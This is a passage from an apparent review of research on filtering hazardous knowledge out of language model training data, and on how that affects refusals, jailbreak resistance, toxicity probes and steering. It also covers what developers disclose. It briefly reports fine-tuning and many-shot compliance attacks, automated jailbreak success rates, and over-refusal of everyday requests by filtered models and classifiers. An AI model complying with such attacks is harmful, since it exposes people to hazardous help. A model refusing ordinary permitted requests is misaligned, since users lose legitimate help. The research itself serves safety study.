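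Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking did not, because the method also interferes with how a model processes hazardous text. No defense withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

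This is mildly encouraging for recognizing dangerous requests. If a user pastes a page from the Pellin's manual into the prompt and asks about the dial, a filtered model could probably work out that the dial opens the lock without a key, which is the fact it needs to see the risk. An RMU model might be unable to use the same page, because the words on it would trigger the junk. But the experiment tested only whether models could find an answer in a passage, not whether they could judge a request.

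### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how their filtered models respond to dangerous requests. They gave the models no chat training, so there were no trained refusals to test. Because the models are public, other researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same refusal training and compare them.

Rathi and Radford did something similar with medicine. They gave their largest models ordinary chat training, then asked them common health questions. Models trained with token filtering gave 10 times fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times fewer according to one of its figures. Some replies were fluent but false, while another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over.

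A model can therefore produce both fabrications and gibberish from lack of knowledge alone, so broken text from an unlearned model doesn't prove that unlearning scrambled its activations. But these were small models that had missed an entire subject. A larger model that had missed only a few thousand papers would probably write much better.

Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer everyday requests normally. On new questions, the model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model trained without medical documents refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

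The researchers suggest that the task was easy for the placeholder model because it only required separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. Linear probes trained to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers worked less well on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. Filtering thus preserved the difference between the removed subject and other text better than it preserved the differences between topics within that subject.

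Recognizing hazards depends on telling dangerous requests from harmless ones within the same subject. The health questions in this experiment were all harmless, and the models were supposed to refuse every one, so the result shows only that a filtered model can learn to refuse a topic.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that trains on all the data but directs what the model learns from unwanted text into designated weights, which a developer can then remove. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. Researchers could make a closer comparison by testing such a model's judgments of danger with and without those weights.

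### Safety training with harmful examples

Some researchers argue that a model needs to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a web dataset. They scored each text for risk from 0 to 5 and, in one version, kept only texts that scored 0. In others, they added risky texts rewritten with explanations and context, then conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and finally educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

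All the models then received the same chat training, which included some refusals, followed by training on school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Data in the first stage of training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All texts, unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only texts scored 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten risky texts | 33.6 |
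| With refusals as well | 25.1 |
| With moral education as well | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe texts failed to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. They may be right, but they also note that keeping only the safest texts sacrifices factual coverage, so the model may have been worse in general. It is also hard to attribute the later improvements to understanding, because one of the additions consisted of the behavior that the test measured.

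Right after chat training, the standard model and the model with the full set of safety measures both complied with almost no harmful requests. The large differences appeared only after the mathematics training, so the table may reflect how well refusals persist through later training more than how well each model recognizes harm.

A fairer test of recognition would include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues tried 300 of these and found no sign that the safety measures caused extra refusals, although they mention a modest increase in their introduction. These results are promising, but they are for all the measures combined, so they don't show what exposure to harmful text contributes by itself.

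O'Brien and colleagues later attacked two of these models, one trained on unfiltered data and one trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. When the prompt included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply. This supports the view that filtering out harmful text doesn't by itself make a model refuse.

### Toxic data and the representation of toxicity

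In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internals instead. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum with many abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

They suspected that a model with few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as

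E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

If the direction for toxicity is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for informal writing is (1, 0), their entanglement is 0.6. Pushing activations away from toxicity would then also make the writing more formal. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

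They did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, but they trained linear probes to detect toxic text from its activations. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan data were more accurate on average than those on the model with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference is statistically clear but small, so probes on the model trained on clean text separated toxic from harmless text almost as well.

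The effect on steering was larger. Without steering, adding 10% 4chan data raised the toxicity of the model's writing from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100 on one set of prompts. With weak steering away from toxicity, that model scored 16.3 and the model trained on clean text scored 36.3, while the two predicted ordinary text about equally well. On a second set of prompts, the gap under weak steering was only 4.7 points.

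Kenneth Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the jailbreak succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained on 10% 4chan data, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, the rates were 80% and 82%, so exposure to toxic text gave no protection by itself.

### How far toxicity resembles a technical hazard

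O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile these findings with their own by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't require precise facts, so a model can learn it from almost any text. This distinction is plausible, but it leaves out the ability to recognize a dangerous request, which is neither a scientific fact nor a tendency to behave badly.

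Toxicity is a reasonable comparison for requests that state a harmful aim, because a model can often recognize both from their wording and can learn what malice looks like from news, novels and arguments. A filter for virology terms would leave most of that text, so the model would probably still recognize that someone who wants to start an epidemic means harm. Maini and colleagues' filter was more likely to weaken this recognition because it removed many kinds of harmful content, including texts about violence and fraud.

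The comparison is much weaker for requests whose danger lies in a technical detail, which neither study tested. Abusive posts are examples of what a toxicity detector has to find, whereas a virology paper may supply a fact that makes a request dangerous without showing anyone trying to misuse it. Training on more virology papers might therefore help a model learn what a technique can do, but it would help less in teaching the model to recognize suspicious requests.

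### What developers disclose about released models

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, states that the company filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company also cut several biology datasets by about half and trained the models to refuse certain unsafe requests. Because the models also had refusal training and there is no unfiltered version for comparison, their refusals can't show what filtering changed.

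O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details about what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about this.

In an experiment published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. They call this a 33% reduction because the filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They didn't test refusals or resistance to fine-tuning, and they don't say whether any released model used the filter.

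Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes data filtering only in general terms, as methods "including deduplication and classification". The company treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical and biological weapons. It relies on safeguards such as classifiers that check conversations in real time, so it evidently doesn't count on the model lacking hazardous knowledge.

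SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cybersecurity tasks, but the model became more capable anyway. In tests that Quartz (2026) described, it found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5. It turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. Withholding practice in attacks is a much weaker measure than filtering out texts about them, but the result shows that general ability can make up for some missing training.

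The public statement that comes closest to describing unlearning is about an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which could mean unlearning, filtering or less practice on cyber tasks. For Fable 5, Anthropic used classifiers outside the model's weights, and CyberScoop reported that the company acknowledged harmless requests sometimes trigger them.

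Not all developers filter training data for specific hazards yet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Beam's developers trained a separate model on safety and combined its behavior with that of a more capable one, so the released model's refusals would come mainly from safety training rather than gaps in its knowledge.
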